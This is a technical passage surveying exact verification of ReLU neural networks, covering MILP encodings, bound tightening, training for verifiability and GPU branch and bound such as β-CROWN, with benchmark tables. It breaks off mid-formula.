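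MIPVerify uses separate bounds in the four constraints. It computes these bounds for the box around each image, instead of once for all possible images, and uses progressive tightening to decide which bounds to compute with an LP. It also drops every label that cannot have the highest score under these bounds. The commercial solver Gurobi then solves the remaining program.

The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 ReLUs and classified CIFAR-10 images. At ε = 8/255, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31 percent of the test images. Earlier complete verifiers had handled MNIST networks several orders of magnitude smaller.

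On small MNIST networks, MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen wrong label. The Reluplex times came from another paper, so the hardware may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain a factor of 100. The exact answers also showed that, on these networks, which were not trained for robustness, the largest distance the fast methods of the time could certify was less than half the true one.

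For an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, MIPVerify gave a definite answer for every test image at ε = 0.1. The network failed on exactly 4.38 percent of them, counting both ordinary errors and images with a counterexample in the box. Before this, the figure was known only to lie between 4.11 percent, the lower bound from a strong gradient-based attack, and 5.82 percent, the upper bound from the best certificates. The full run took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

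Tjeng and colleagues removed the design choices one at a time and verified the same network again to measure what each contributed. The times are averages per image.

| Version of MIPVerify | Computing bounds | Solving the MILP | Average nodes searched | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 1.9 | 0% |
| LPs for all bounds, with no interval step first | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 1.9 | 0% |
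| Bounds valid for every possible image | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| One shared M | 4,465 s | 133 s | 1,279 | 3% |

The third row is the most direct test of bound quality. The question and the form of the encoding are the same, but the bounds are looser because they cover all images instead of one small box, and solving takes about 700 times as long. (The time for computing bounds in that row excludes about an hour of work that the tool does once and reuses for every image.) Replacing l and u with a shared M raises the total time about 1,300-fold. Most of that increase is in computing the bounds, which MIPVerify also does with LPs built from the encoding.

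These ratios come from a single network that suits the method unusually well. Its training minimised a bound derived from an LP, and on average only 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable. For more than 95 percent of the images, the solver never had to branch.

A second network had the same architecture but was trained differently, using adversarial examples. It had 546 unstable ReLUs on average and took 136 seconds per image, compared with 3.5 for the first network. A third had only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were unstable and the bounds never eliminated a label. It averaged 312 seconds per image, and the solver timed out on 16 percent of the images. The total number of ReLUs is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of unstable ReLUs is a better but imperfect guide, since the CIFAR-10 network had about 1,900 unstable ReLUs and needed only 15 seconds per image.

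Tjeng and colleagues also made the 500-ReLU network easier to verify by setting the smallest 80 percent of the weights in the first layer and the smallest 25 percent in the second to zero, then rescaling the rest. Ordinary test error rose from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, while the average verification time fell from 312 to 70 seconds. The proven upper limit on the share of vulnerable images fell from 30.81 to 18.26 percent. This limit applies only to the altered network, so anyone relying on it has to deploy that network.

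The choice of solver also affected speed. On the 4,804-ReLU network, Gurobi averaged 3.5 seconds per image, while the open-source solvers Cbc and GLPK averaged 19 and 36 seconds. GLPK timed out on almost 4 percent of the images.

### Constraints over the whole input vector

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a ReLU as a function of z alone. But z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs, and many different inputs can give the same z. The triangle gives the same output bounds for all of them, so a relaxation that uses the inputs themselves can be tighter.

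*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018; final version 2020) illustrates the gap with a neuron whose input is z = x1 + x2 − 1.5, where x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, z is −0.5 and the true output is 0. This point is a corner of the square of possible inputs, so it is not an average of other points in the square, and the tightest convex relaxation allows only the true output there. The big-M relaxation also allows 0.25.

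The gap can grow without limit as the number of inputs increases. Suppose a neuron adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the sum and the true output are both 0, but the big-M relaxation allows an output as large as n/2.

One way to close the gap is to give each neuron its own copy of its inputs, split into a part for the "on" state and a part for the "off" state. This extended formulation gives the tightest possible relaxation of a single neuron but makes the program much larger. For a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, the big-M encoding needs 2,784 continuous variables and the extended one needs about 1.8 million. The extended formulation also does not make the relaxation of the whole network tight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that this relaxation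 can still mix incompatible activation patterns.

Anderson and colleagues obtain the same tightness for each neuron without any extra continuous variables. Let the neuron's input be z = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, with each xi in a known range. Write si for the end of that range that makes wi·xi smallest and ti for the end that makes it largest. For each i, choose one of two terms:

wi(xi − si(1 − δ)) or wi·ti·δ

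Then a is at most bδ plus the sum of the chosen terms. Every combination of choices gives a valid constraint. Choosing the first term for every input gives a ≤ z − l(1 − δ), and choosing the second for every input gives a ≤ uδ, with l and u computed by intervals. These are the two big-M constraints that contain δ. The new constraints come from choosing the first term for some inputs and the second for the rest.

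There are 2^n combinations, or about 10^236 for a neuron connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, which is too many to list. The solver instead solves the relaxation with the big-M constraints alone, then looks for the constraint in the family that the solution violates most. Each input contributes its own term to the sum, so the solver can find this constraint by picking the smaller of the two terms for each input, which takes n comparisons. If the solution violates that constraint, the solver adds it and solves again. Otherwise, the solution satisfies the entire family.

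In the running example, the relaxation's best solution was x1 = x2 = 0 with δ = 0.5 and y1 = 0.5. For x1, which has weight −1 and ranges from 0 to 1, s is 1 and t is 0. The two terms are 0.5 and 0, so the second is smaller. For x2, which has weight 1, s is 0 and t is 1. The terms are 0 and 0.5, so the first is smaller. Adding the chosen terms gives the constraint

y1 ≤ x2.

The constraint y1 ≤ x2 is valid because ReLU(x2 − x1) cannot exceed x2 when neither input is negative. The solution violates it, since y1 is 0.5 and x2 is 0. With this constraint added, p = y1 − x1 − x2 is at most −x1, so the relaxation gives a maximum of 0. This is the true maximum, so the solver no longer needs to branch.

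The constraints are the tightest possible for each neuron separately, but in a larger network, combining them does not produce the tightest possible relaxation of the whole network. They assume that a neuron's inputs can vary independently within their ranges, which is true of pixels in a box but usually not of the outputs of a hidden layer.

Anderson and colleagues tested the method on two MNIST networks with the same architecture, each containing 692 ReLUs. One was trained in the standard way and the other with L1 regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights. They ran 100 robustness checks on each network with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes per check. The table gives the shifted geometric mean of the solving times.

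| Formulation | Standard training | L1 regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, no cutting planes | 1,800 s | 1,646 s |
| Big-M, with Gurobi's own cutting planes | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M plus the new constraints | 174 s | 9 s |

Without any cutting planes, every check on the first network timed out. Gurobi's general-purpose cuts helped, but 79 of the 100 checks still didn't finish. With the new constraints, solving was about 7 times faster than with Gurobi's cuts on the first network and 47 times faster on the second, where every check finished within two minutes.

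Bounds fixed 28 percent of the ReLUs in the first network and 73 percent in the second, so the new constraints helped most where bounds had already removed most of the binary variables. This suggests that stronger constraints work best alongside good bounds and cannot replace them, though the evidence comes from a single small architecture. The constraints are most likely to help when neurons have many inputs and the solver would otherwise branch heavily. They help little on networks like MIPVerify's best case, where the first relaxation already settles nearly every image.

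Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, propose a compromise that divides each neuron's inputs into groups and builds the tightest relaxation over the groups' partial sums. This gives the tightest relaxation of the neuron when every input has its own group. Using fewer groups makes the program smaller but the relaxation looser. They report that these intermediate versions outperform the earlier formulations.

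Even so, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes big-M as still the most widely used formulation, and *Relaxation-Informed Training* attributes its popularity to its simplicity. However, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, none of the leading competition tools now relies on a compact MILP alone.

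## Using the solver to tighten the bounds before the final check

Optimisation-based bound tightening uses the solver to find the smallest and largest values a neuron's input can reach, given the constraints that describe the earlier layers. These values replace the neuron's bounds, l and u. This means solving up to two optimisation problems per neuron, so a network with 500 unstable ReLUs may need 1,000 before the final check begins.

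### One layer after another

The verifier starts by using intervals or linear propagation to compute quick bounds on every neuron. If the inputs form a box, interval bounds are exact in the first hidden layer, so they need no tightening. In the second layer, the verifier minimises and maximises the input of each neuron that is still unstable, subject to the encoding of the first layer. It puts the new bounds into the encoding of the second layer, drops the binary variable of every neuron that has become stable, and moves on to the third. Tighter bounds in one layer therefore make the problems in all later layers tighter and often smaller.

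Each of these problems can be a MILP or its LP relaxation. The MILP gives the neuron's exact range if the solver has enough time. The LP is usually much faster to solve, and its range is wider but still valid.

Suppose p in the running example feeds one more ReLU. Interval bounds put p between −2 and 1, so the new neuron is unstable. The lower bound is exact, since p = −2 at x1 = x2 = 1. Maximising p with the LP gives 0.5, which leaves the neuron unstable. Maximising it with the MILP gives 0, which proves the neuron is always off, so its binary variable can be removed. Linear propagation also gave 0.5, because with the best slopes it matches an LP that starts from the same bounds. A tighter bound requires binary variables or stronger constraints, such as those of Anderson and colleagues.

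### When to stop

The solver can often stop before it finds the exact minimum or maximum of a neuron's input, because the exact value doesn't matter once the neuron is known to be always on or always off. If the solver is maximising the input and has shown that the maximum is at most zero, the neuron is always off. If it is minimising the input and has shown that the minimum is at least zero, the neuron is always on.

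Some neurons can't become stable because they are active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Running the network on a few hundred sampled inputs identifies many of them with very little computation. Tightening their bounds still shrinks their triangles, but if time is short, the verifier can leave them until last.

For the remaining neurons, the usual rule is to set a time limit. A solver that runs out of time still returns a valid bound. While maximising, branch and bound tracks the best value found at an actual point and a ceiling, called the dual bound, from the relaxations of the sub-problems still open. The true maximum lies between these two values, and the dual bound only falls as the search continues, so it is a valid u whenever the solver stops.

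Setting the upper bound u to the best value found, instead of the dual bound, would make the verifier unsound. In the running example, a solver that stops before branching might have found p = −1, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1, with a dual bound of 0.5. Setting u = 0.5 is safe, but setting u = −1 would exclude the origin, where p is 0, and the final MILP could then miss a real counterexample. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (Badilla, Goycoolea and colleagues, 2023) uses the dual bound when the solver doesn't finish, and keeps the existing bound in the rare cases where no dual bound is available.

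The problems for neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another, so different processors can solve them at the same time. The layers still have to be processed in order, because each uses the bounds from the one before.

This kind of tightening normally happens once, before the search. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes that existing branch-and-bound verifiers generally keep their initial hidden-layer bounds throughout the search, because tightening them again in every sub-problem takes too much computation.

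### Whether tightening repays its time

To measure this trade-off, Badilla and colleagues trained 96 fully connected networks on MNIST, covering four architectures, two kinds of regularisation at three strengths, and four levels of pruning. For every neuron they computed a MILP bound with a one-hour time limit, an LP bound, and a "naive" bound that needs no solver.

The LP bounds were close to the MILP bounds. In the worst case, in the last layer of a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the LP bound was twice as large as the MILP bound. The relative difference grew exponentially from layer to layer, so solving the MILP tightens the bounds only slightly near the input and more near the output.

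They then took one network of each architecture and looked for a misclassified image near each of ten test images, allowing an hour per problem. The solver finished the most problems with MILP bounds, followed by LP bounds and then naive ones. LP bounds did best overall when they counted every problem in which the solver had narrowed the optimum to within 1 percent, and beat MILP bounds on the network with two layers of 800 neurons. Verification depends only on the sign of the minimum margin, so a gap of 1 percent is usually good enough. Naive bounds worked about as well as the others on shallow networks, but MILP bounds worked best on the deepest ones. Badilla and colleagues suggest using naive bounds in the first layers, LPs in the middle and MILPs in the deepest layers.

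Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about solving time. The verification times leave out the time spent on tightening, because a user who solves many problems with the same bounds computes them only once. For a single check, the reported times therefore understate the total time needed with LP or MILP bounds. The naive bound is also cruder than any method a modern verifier would use. It gives every neuron in a layer the same range, computed from the largest bound in the previous layer and the largest row sum of absolute weights. In the running example, it puts p between −4 and 4, while interval bounds give −2 to 1.

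In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) used intervals as the baseline instead. They trained 1,080 small networks, with one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, to imitate three standard test functions of two variables. The solver then had to find each network's minimum output over the whole input domain. Compared with intervals, LP tightening cut the width of the ranges by roughly half and raised the share of stable neurons by 5.5 percentage points on average. Solving time fell by 43 percent on problems that the solver finished with both sets of bounds, but the number of problems it finished within five minutes hardly changed. They did not try MILP tightening, arguing that it quickly takes more time than it later saves.

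Smaller coefficients have little value in themselves, as another part of the same paper shows. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's function unchanged. Plate and colleagues choose these factors to make the weights small, which shrank the hidden-layer bounds of a ten-layer network about as much as LP tightening did. However, rescaling multiplies l, u and the neuron's output by the same factor, so it cannot make an unstable neuron stable. The bounds on the network's output also stay the same. The number of neurons that become stable and the minimum of the relaxation are better measures of whether tightening has worked.

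### Tightening over a window of layers

MILP tightening is slow mainly because the problems grow with depth. To bound a neuron in the sixth layer exactly, the solver has to handle the unstable neurons in all five earlier layers. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues, 2024) limits this growth by encoding only a window of the last few layers before the neuron, then sliding the window forward through the network.

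With a window of three linear layers, for example, the solver bounds the neurons of layers 2 and 3 using everything from the input onwards. For layer 4, it starts from the outputs of layer 1 instead of the input. Earlier steps have already given a range for each of those outputs, but the solver lets them vary independently within their ranges.

The window ignores any relationship between the neurons at its start, so the bounds are looser but still valid. In the running example, a window that started at y1 and y2 would contain only the formula p = y1 − y2, with y1 in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2], and the solver would return the interval bound of 1. Including the previous layer gives the exact answer of 0.

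Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a competition benchmark of MNIST classifiers with two, four or six ReLU layers of 256 neurons each. The window covered two linear layers in the shallowest network, three in the middle one and five in the deepest. Each solver call was limited to 30 seconds and stopped early if it determined the neuron's sign. With 512 processor threads, two per neuron, each layer took at most a minute. After tightening, Gurobi solved the final MILP, and the total time limit was 20 minutes per instance. The table covers 85 of the 90 instances, because the software for α-CROWN failed on the other five. The table's first two columns of figures are averages over the neurons after the first ReLU layer.

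| Source of the bounds | Unstable neurons | Width of range | Time for bounds | Time for final MILP | Instances decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 634 | 2,028 | 3.5 s | 709 s | 37 |
| CROWN | 302 | 96 | 3.5 s | 346 s | 62 |
| α-CROWN | 269 | 54 | 4.9 s | 341 s | 61 |
| MILPs over all earlier layers | 102 | 12.9 | 121 s | 81 s | 79 |
| MILPs over a window | 102 | 12.4 | 90 s | 65 s | 80 |

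These times do include the tightening, and here it saves more time than it takes. The windowed method spends 85 seconds more than α-CROWN on bounds but 276 seconds less on the final MILP. It also decides 19 more instances.

The window gives slightly narrower ranges than MILPs over all earlier layers, even though those MILPs use more information. This is probably because larger problems are more likely to reach the 30-second limit and return a loose dual bound. With unlimited time, the ranges from the full MILPs would be at least as narrow as those from the window.

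The windowed method solved instances 48, 78 and 83 of the benchmark, which the leading complete verifiers of the time could not solve. It took less than five minutes on instance 48, which no complete verifier in the competition had solved.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the window size and the time limit on that instance. A window of two linear layers made no neurons stable in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three made almost as many stable as the full problems did. Without the time limit, tightening those two layers took more than four hours, even with 24 threads per problem, and made hardly any more neurons stable.

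Repeating these results depends on the hardware. Ninety seconds on 512 threads uses up to 13 hours of processor time. On a desktop computer with 16 threads, the same work could take more than 45 minutes, over twice the limit for a whole instance, while CROWN needs a few seconds on one GPU. Even on the 512-thread machine, the fast methods decided more instances when the time limit was short. MILP tightening is therefore better reserved for instances that bound propagation has failed to settle, or for bounds that many checks will share.

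### Fewer binary variables in the last layer

Tightening also takes less computation when each problem has fewer binary variables. *SART*, by Xu and colleagues, reduces their number with a rule about signs.

Suppose the solver is minimising a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, and one of these outputs, a = ReLU(z), has a positive weight. The encoding requires a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Minimising the sum pushes a down to the larger of these two limits, max(0, z), which is the correct value. The constraints that contain the binary variable don't affect the answer, so the verifier can leave out both the constraints and the variable. If the weight is negative, minimising pushes a up. Without a binary variable, a would rise to the upper edge of the triangle, so the verifier has to keep the variable. When the solver is maximising, the two cases swap.

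Xu and colleagues derive the rule by writing ReLU(z) as (z + |z|)/2. A minimisation problem is an ordinary LP if |z| has a positive coefficient in the objective, but it needs a binary variable if the coefficient is negative.

The running example has one unstable neuron, y1, which has a positive coefficient in p. Minimising p therefore needs no binary variable, and a single LP gives the exact minimum, −2. Maximising p does need a binary variable, as the branching in the previous section showed.

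Tightening a neuron's bounds requires one minimisation and one maximisation. Each unstable neuron that feeds it needs a binary variable in only one of the two problems, which halves the total number of binary variables for the last hidden layer. Unstable neurons in earlier layers usually need one in both problems, because each feeds several neurons in the next layer, and increasing its output may raise some of them and lower others.

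Xu and colleagues also claim that, if P ≠ NP, no exact encoding can use fewer binary variables. This can be true only of the worst case, because if all the weights after the first layer are positive, minimising the output pushes every ReLU down at once and the problem is an LP. They further show that the worst-case work of computing both bounds is lowest when the last layer has equal numbers of positive and negative weights. With 20 unstable neurons, an even split gives at most 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 on/off patterns across both problems, compared with about a million if all the weights have the same sign. They have not tested whether balanced networks are easier to verify in practice. The final check needs only the minimum, for which fewer negative weights are always better, so an even split is not the best case there.

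### LayerABS and its three stages

A saving confined to the last hidden layer would matter little in a deep network. But when a verifier tightens bounds layer by layer, each layer becomes the last one in turn. Xu and colleagues built a verifier, LayerABS, around this observation. It tries three methods in order and stops at the first that settles the question:

1. It computes bounds on the whole network with DeepPoly, using no binary variables.
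2. It encodes the last two layers exactly and keeps DeepPoly's linear constraints for the earlier ones.
3. It encodes every layer exactly.

The partial encoding resembles the sliding window of Zhao and colleagues, which keeps only ranges, but it keeps linear constraints that connect the start of the window to the input. The first two methods rely on relaxed constraints, so only the full encoding can return "violated".

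Xu and colleagues compared LayerABS with three complete verifiers on six MNIST networks, using 100 correctly classified images per network and a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and β-CROWN is the branch-and-bound method inside α,β-CROWN. The table shows how many images each verifier timed out on. It also includes two variants that separate the effects of the stages and the sign rule. One is LayerABS with an ordinary MILP encoding, and the other uses that encoding exactly in all layers, with no stages.

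| Layers × neurons | LayerABS | LayerABS, ordinary encoding | Ordinary encoding, no stages | MIPVerify | Marabou | β-CROWN (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 50 | 13 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 48 | 53 |
| 5 × 80 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 54 | 51 |
| 6 × 100 | 17 | 17 | 38 | 34 | 58 | 49 |
| 9 × 100 | 16 | 17 | 48 | 33 | 69 | 55 |
| 10 × 80 | 10 | 12 | 27 | 23 | 55 | 42 |
| 9 × 200 | 25 | 26 | 79 | 47 | 60 | 41 |

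The stages account for most of the improvement. On the largest network, they cut the number of timeouts from 79 to 26, and the sign rule then removed one more. Within LayerABS, the new encoding reduced the mean time by 2.8 to 8.6 percent. This understates its effect on the MILPs, because the mean includes timeouts and images that DeepPoly settles without any MILP. When both are excluded, the reduction was 6.9 to 27.3 percent.

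The sign rule may matter more on hard problems. Xu and colleagues took seven images from tests on another network that had come close to the time limit, raised the limit to 20,000 seconds, and ran both encodings without stages. The new encoding was 1.3 to 2.6 times faster. Its advantage over a well-built MILP is still uncertain because both encodings in these tests used a single constant for each neuron, M = max(|l|, |u|), instead of using l and u separately.

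DeepPoly alone verified between 14 and 43 of the 100 images, depending on the network. The partial encoding verified another 37 to 54. The full encoding settled a substantial number of images only on the two smallest networks, and no more than two on each of the other four. These results agree with the advice of Badilla and colleagues to use the most computationally demanding bounds on the deepest layers.

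LayerABS would probably do better with a time limit on each solver call. Xu and colleagues tested an incomplete version that omits the full encoding, encodes the last three layers exactly and limits each call to 30 seconds. On the largest network, it proved 86 images, compared with 75 for the complete version, and took less time on average. The complete version had no such limit, and all 25 of its timeouts on that network occurred during the partial encoding. Xu and colleagues say they left the limit out to preserve completeness, but the method would remain complete with a limit on the tightening problems, since a dual bound is always valid and the final MILP remains exact with looser bounds.

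The incomplete version also verified slightly more images than PRIMA, a verifier whose relaxations cover several neurons at once, and took 32 to 45 percent less time.

The comparison with β-CROWN deserves less weight. Xu and colleagues ran it with default settings, which seem to have suited the test badly. β-CROWN reported no counterexamples on any network, although the other three verifiers each found between 11 and 13 on the smallest one. A quick search for counterexamples before the proof attempt would probably have found some of them. On the smallest network, timeouts account for nearly all of β-CROWN's mean running time, so it settled the remaining images almost at once and settled no more in the rest of the 2,000 seconds. Running it on a GPU instead of an ordinary processor changed the number of timeouts by at most one per network.

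The networks are also small. The largest has about 1,800 neurons, a size MILP solvers tend to handle well. α,β-CROWN, the full competition tool, can also pass its bounds to a MILP solver on small networks. The results support adding stages to a MILP verifier, but they don't show that LayerABS would beat a well-tuned α,β-CROWN.

### Training networks that need less tightening

All these methods take the network as given. Whoever trains the network can also make its bounds tight from the start. Gowal and colleagues did this by including interval bounds on the output in the training loss. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) instead adds penalties aimed at the quantities that make a MILP hard:

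- The width penalty is the average of u − l over the hidden neurons.
- The stability penalty is the average distance to stability. An unstable neuron contributes the smaller of −l and u, and a stable one contributes nothing.
- The gap penalty measures how far the LP relaxation strays from the true output at a training input.

A neuron with range [−0.2, 3] adds 3.2 to the sum used in the width penalty but only 0.2 to the sum used in the stability penalty, because shifting its range up by 0.2 would make it always on. The training program can compute the gradients of both penalties by running interval propagation at each step and differentiating through it.

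To compute the gap penalty, the program fixes the input at a training example and solves an LP for the lowest output the relaxation allows. The network has only one true output at that input, so any difference between it and the LP's minimum is slack in the relaxation. LP solvers return the sensitivity of the optimum to each constraint, which the program uses to compute the gradient.

The tests used a similar task to those of Plate and colleagues, which was to find the minimum output of a network that imitates a known function. The table shows results for the hardest two-variable function, using networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons and a penalty weight of 0.0001. The solver had a time limit of 1,800 seconds.

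| Penalty during training | Unstable neurons, out of 125 | LP gap | Time to solve the MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 778 | over 1,800 s |
| Width | 99 | 8.5 | 470 s |
| Stability | 101 | 12.7 | 492 s |
| Gap | 125 | 0.02 | 592 s |
| Width and gap | 100 | 0.00 | 2.5 s |

The gap penalty alone nearly eliminated the slack but left every neuron unstable. The width penalty alone made about a fifth of the neurons stable but left some slack. Using both penalties made the MILP at least 700 times faster to solve than using neither.

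At this weight, the penalties did not reduce accuracy. Averaged over three functions, five-layer networks trained with both penalties had 11 percent lower test error than networks trained without penalties. At 100 times the weight, their test error was about 43 times higher. Training with both penalties took roughly ten times as long as ordinary training, mostly because of the LPs.

An older stability penalty, which Xiao and colleagues designed for verification, had almost no effect at the same weight. It uses the formula −tanh(1 + ul), which is nearly flat when l and u are far from zero on opposite sides, so training gets almost no signal to move them. With l = −5 and u = 5, the tanh is indistinguishable from −1, and bounds over a whole input domain are often that wide. Xiao and colleagues worked with small boxes around images, which give narrower ranges, and there the penalty sped up MILP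 verification considerably. None of the tests here involved verifying a classifier on small boxes, so they don't show whether the new penalties would help in that setting.

Pruning, which deletes weights that contribute little to a network's output, also tightens bounds. The width of a neuron's interval grows with the absolute value of each weight, so deleting a weight can never widen it. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* reports that this effect builds up with depth and helps deep, narrow networks most. In tests on more than 1,000 networks, pruning made optimisation 10 to 10,000 times faster, with the largest gains on the most complex networks. But deleting a weight can also shift the interval and make a stable neuron unstable. If z = x1 − 3x2, with x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2, then z is never above −2 and the neuron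 is always off. Without the second weight, z runs from −1 to 1, so the neuron needs a binary variable.

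## Branch and bound on graphics processors, with cuts from the solver

Tighter bounds make the search smaller, but hard instances still require a search. A general MILP solver solves a linear program (LP) on an ordinary processor at every step of that search. Bunel and colleagues found that one LP took more than two seconds on an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs. At that rate, a search could bound fewer than 1,800 cases within their one-hour limit, too few to try all 2,048 on/off combinations of eleven neurons. The specialised verifiers that overtook MILP solvers instead use propagation to bound each case, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once.

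### One scheme behind the early verifiers

Among the first complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet came from satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), a field that combines logical search with arithmetic solvers, while others passed a MILP to a commercial solver. Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet, like MILP solvers, run branch and bound, and that they differ in how they choose the next case, split it and bound the two halves.

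Reluplex and Planet both split an unstable ReLU into "on" and "off" cases, as a MILP solver does when it sets δ to 1 or 0. Planet relaxes the ReLU to a triangle, whereas Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper edge with the flat limit a ≤ u. For a neuron with range [−1, 3], the output at z = 0 can reach 0.75 in Planet's relaxation and 3 in Reluplex's.

Separating the parts let Bunel and colleagues exchange them. One variant kept Planet's splits and relaxation but recomputed the hidden-layer bounds for each subproblem, and it clearly outperformed Planet on ACAS Xu. Another split the input box instead of the ReLUs, each time choosing the input whose split most improved a quick estimate of the bound. With a limit of one hour per property, this second variant settled 98.4 percent of 188 ACAS Xu properties, while Reluplex settled 79.3 percent with a limit of two hours. Some of that gap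 is due to Reluplex's slower LP solver.

Splitting inputs suits ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. Halving the range of one pixel in an image changes very little, so verifiers for image networks usually split ReLUs. To choose which ReLU to split, Bunel and colleagues compute a score for every unstable neuron in a single backward pass. The score estimates how much removing the neuron's relaxation would improve the bound. Its main term is the height of the upper line at z = 0, u|l|/(u − l), multiplied by the neuron's weight in the margin. A later rule, filtered smart branching, takes the few neurons with the best scores, uses propagation to bound both halves of each split, and picks the neuron that improves the bound most.

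### A multiplier for each split

Splitting a neuron gives the verifier two facts in each case. If the neuron is on, its output equals its input (a = z), and its input satisfies z ≥ 0, which rules out part of the input box. Backward substitution can use the equality but not the inequality, because it ends by minimising a linear function over the whole box. *Fast and Complete* bounded its cases this way, so the bounds for each case also covered inputs outside it.

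Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this with one extra number per split. Suppose the backward pass has reached a hidden layer and found

m(x) ≥ c1z1 + … + cnzn + d.

If neuron j is on in this case, the program can subtract βzj from the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0. Every input in the case has zj ≥ 0, so the subtraction cannot raise the right-hand side, and the inequality still holds. If neuron j is off, zj is at most 0 and the program adds βzj instead. The coefficient of zj changes from cj to cj − β or cj + β, and substitution continues as usual.

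β is a Lagrange multiplier. It raises the linear function at inputs that violate the split, so that the function's minimum over the box moves closer to its minimum over the case. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound, and β = 0 gives the CROWN bound. The program adjusts the multipliers and the lower slopes α together by gradient ascent, resetting any negative β to zero. For fixed multipliers, the computation needed for a bound grows with the size of the network at the same rate as CROWN's.

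The output q = y1 − (x2 − x1)/2, used earlier to illustrate α-CROWN, shows what β does. With the first neuron on, y1 = x2 − x1 and q = (x2 − x1)/2. Over the unit square, this is lowest at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where it equals −0.5. But x2 − x1 is −1 at that corner, so the neuron is off there and the corner lies outside the case. Subtracting β(x2 − x1) gives

q ≥ (0.5 − β)(x2 − x1) ≥ −|0.5 − β|.

At β = 0.5 the bound is 0, the exact minimum. The "off" case works the same way with the signs reversed. Without multipliers, both halves would have a bound of −0.5, which is worse than the 0 that α-CROWN found for the whole square.

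### When every neuron is split

Once every unstable neuron is fixed on or off, the case is an exact LP. If the LP's minimum is negative, the input that attains it is a genuine counterexample.

This makes the search complete only if the verifier solves that last LP exactly. A sound but loose lower bound can remain negative when the true minimum is positive, and by then there is nothing left to split. Plain CROWN can get stuck this way, so *Fast and Complete* needed an LP solver as a last resort.

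Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed hidden-layer bounds, β-CROWN gives the same bound as the LP with split constraints when α and β are optimal, and their completeness proof relies on this. A few steps of gradient ascent may not reach the optimal values, so a verifier that still has a negative bound in a fully split case must continue optimising, call an LP solver or return "unknown".

The verifier can also use the multipliers to detect cases that contain no inputs. Suppose two neurons have inputs x2 − x1 and x1 − x2 − 0.5. They cannot both be on, because their inputs add up to −0.5. If the verifier tries that combination and gives both neurons the same multiplier β, the two subtractions add 0.5β to the bound. A linear bound with a minimum of −3 over the box becomes positive once β exceeds 6, and it rises without limit as β grows. The verifier then discards the empty case, which plain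 CROWN might have kept splitting.

### What the GPU gains

The cases in a search share the same weights and differ only in their bounds, slopes and multipliers, so a GPU can bound a batch of them with the same matrix multiplications.

The table shows the effect on the Base network from oval20, a benchmark with 100 robustness properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks. Zhang and colleagues collected these figures, partly from earlier papers, so the hardware varies. A timeout counts as 3,600 seconds. BaBSR is the ReLU-splitting verifier of Bunel and colleagues, and MIPplanet is their MILP encoding with bounds from Planet's relaxation. The verifiers in the last two rows combine bound propagation with a MILP solver, as explained below.

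| Verifier | How it bounds a case | Mean time | Mean branches | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet | MILP solver | 2,850 s | not reported | 68% |
| BaBSR | LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | Propagation, no split multipliers | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN | Propagation with split multipliers | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| α-CROWN + MIP | MILP solver, with α-CROWN bounds | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
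| GCP-CROWN | Propagation with split multipliers and cuts | 4.1 s | 2,581 | 0% |

BaBSR explored about 0.4 branches per second and β-CROWN about 1,800. BaBSR solves an LP for each branch, while β-CROWN only approaches the LP's optimum, but its speed made up for the difference. The choice of which neuron to split also matters. The β-CROWN row uses filtered smart branching. With the older BaBSR score, β-CROWN needed 226 seconds and about 510,000 branches on average, and timed out on 6 percent of the properties.

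### Cuts from the MILP solver

Zhang and colleagues noticed that some properties on which fast verifiers timed out were fairly easy for a MILP solver, which sometimes needed no branching. The solver did better because it finds cutting planes before branching, and these can link neurons several layers apart. The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, so it cannot express such links.

β-CROWN could not use these constraints, partly because many of them contain the binary variables δ, which disappear when the encoding becomes a triangle. GCP-CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, brings δ back. It accepts any constraint of the form

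h·z + g·a + r·δ ≤ d,

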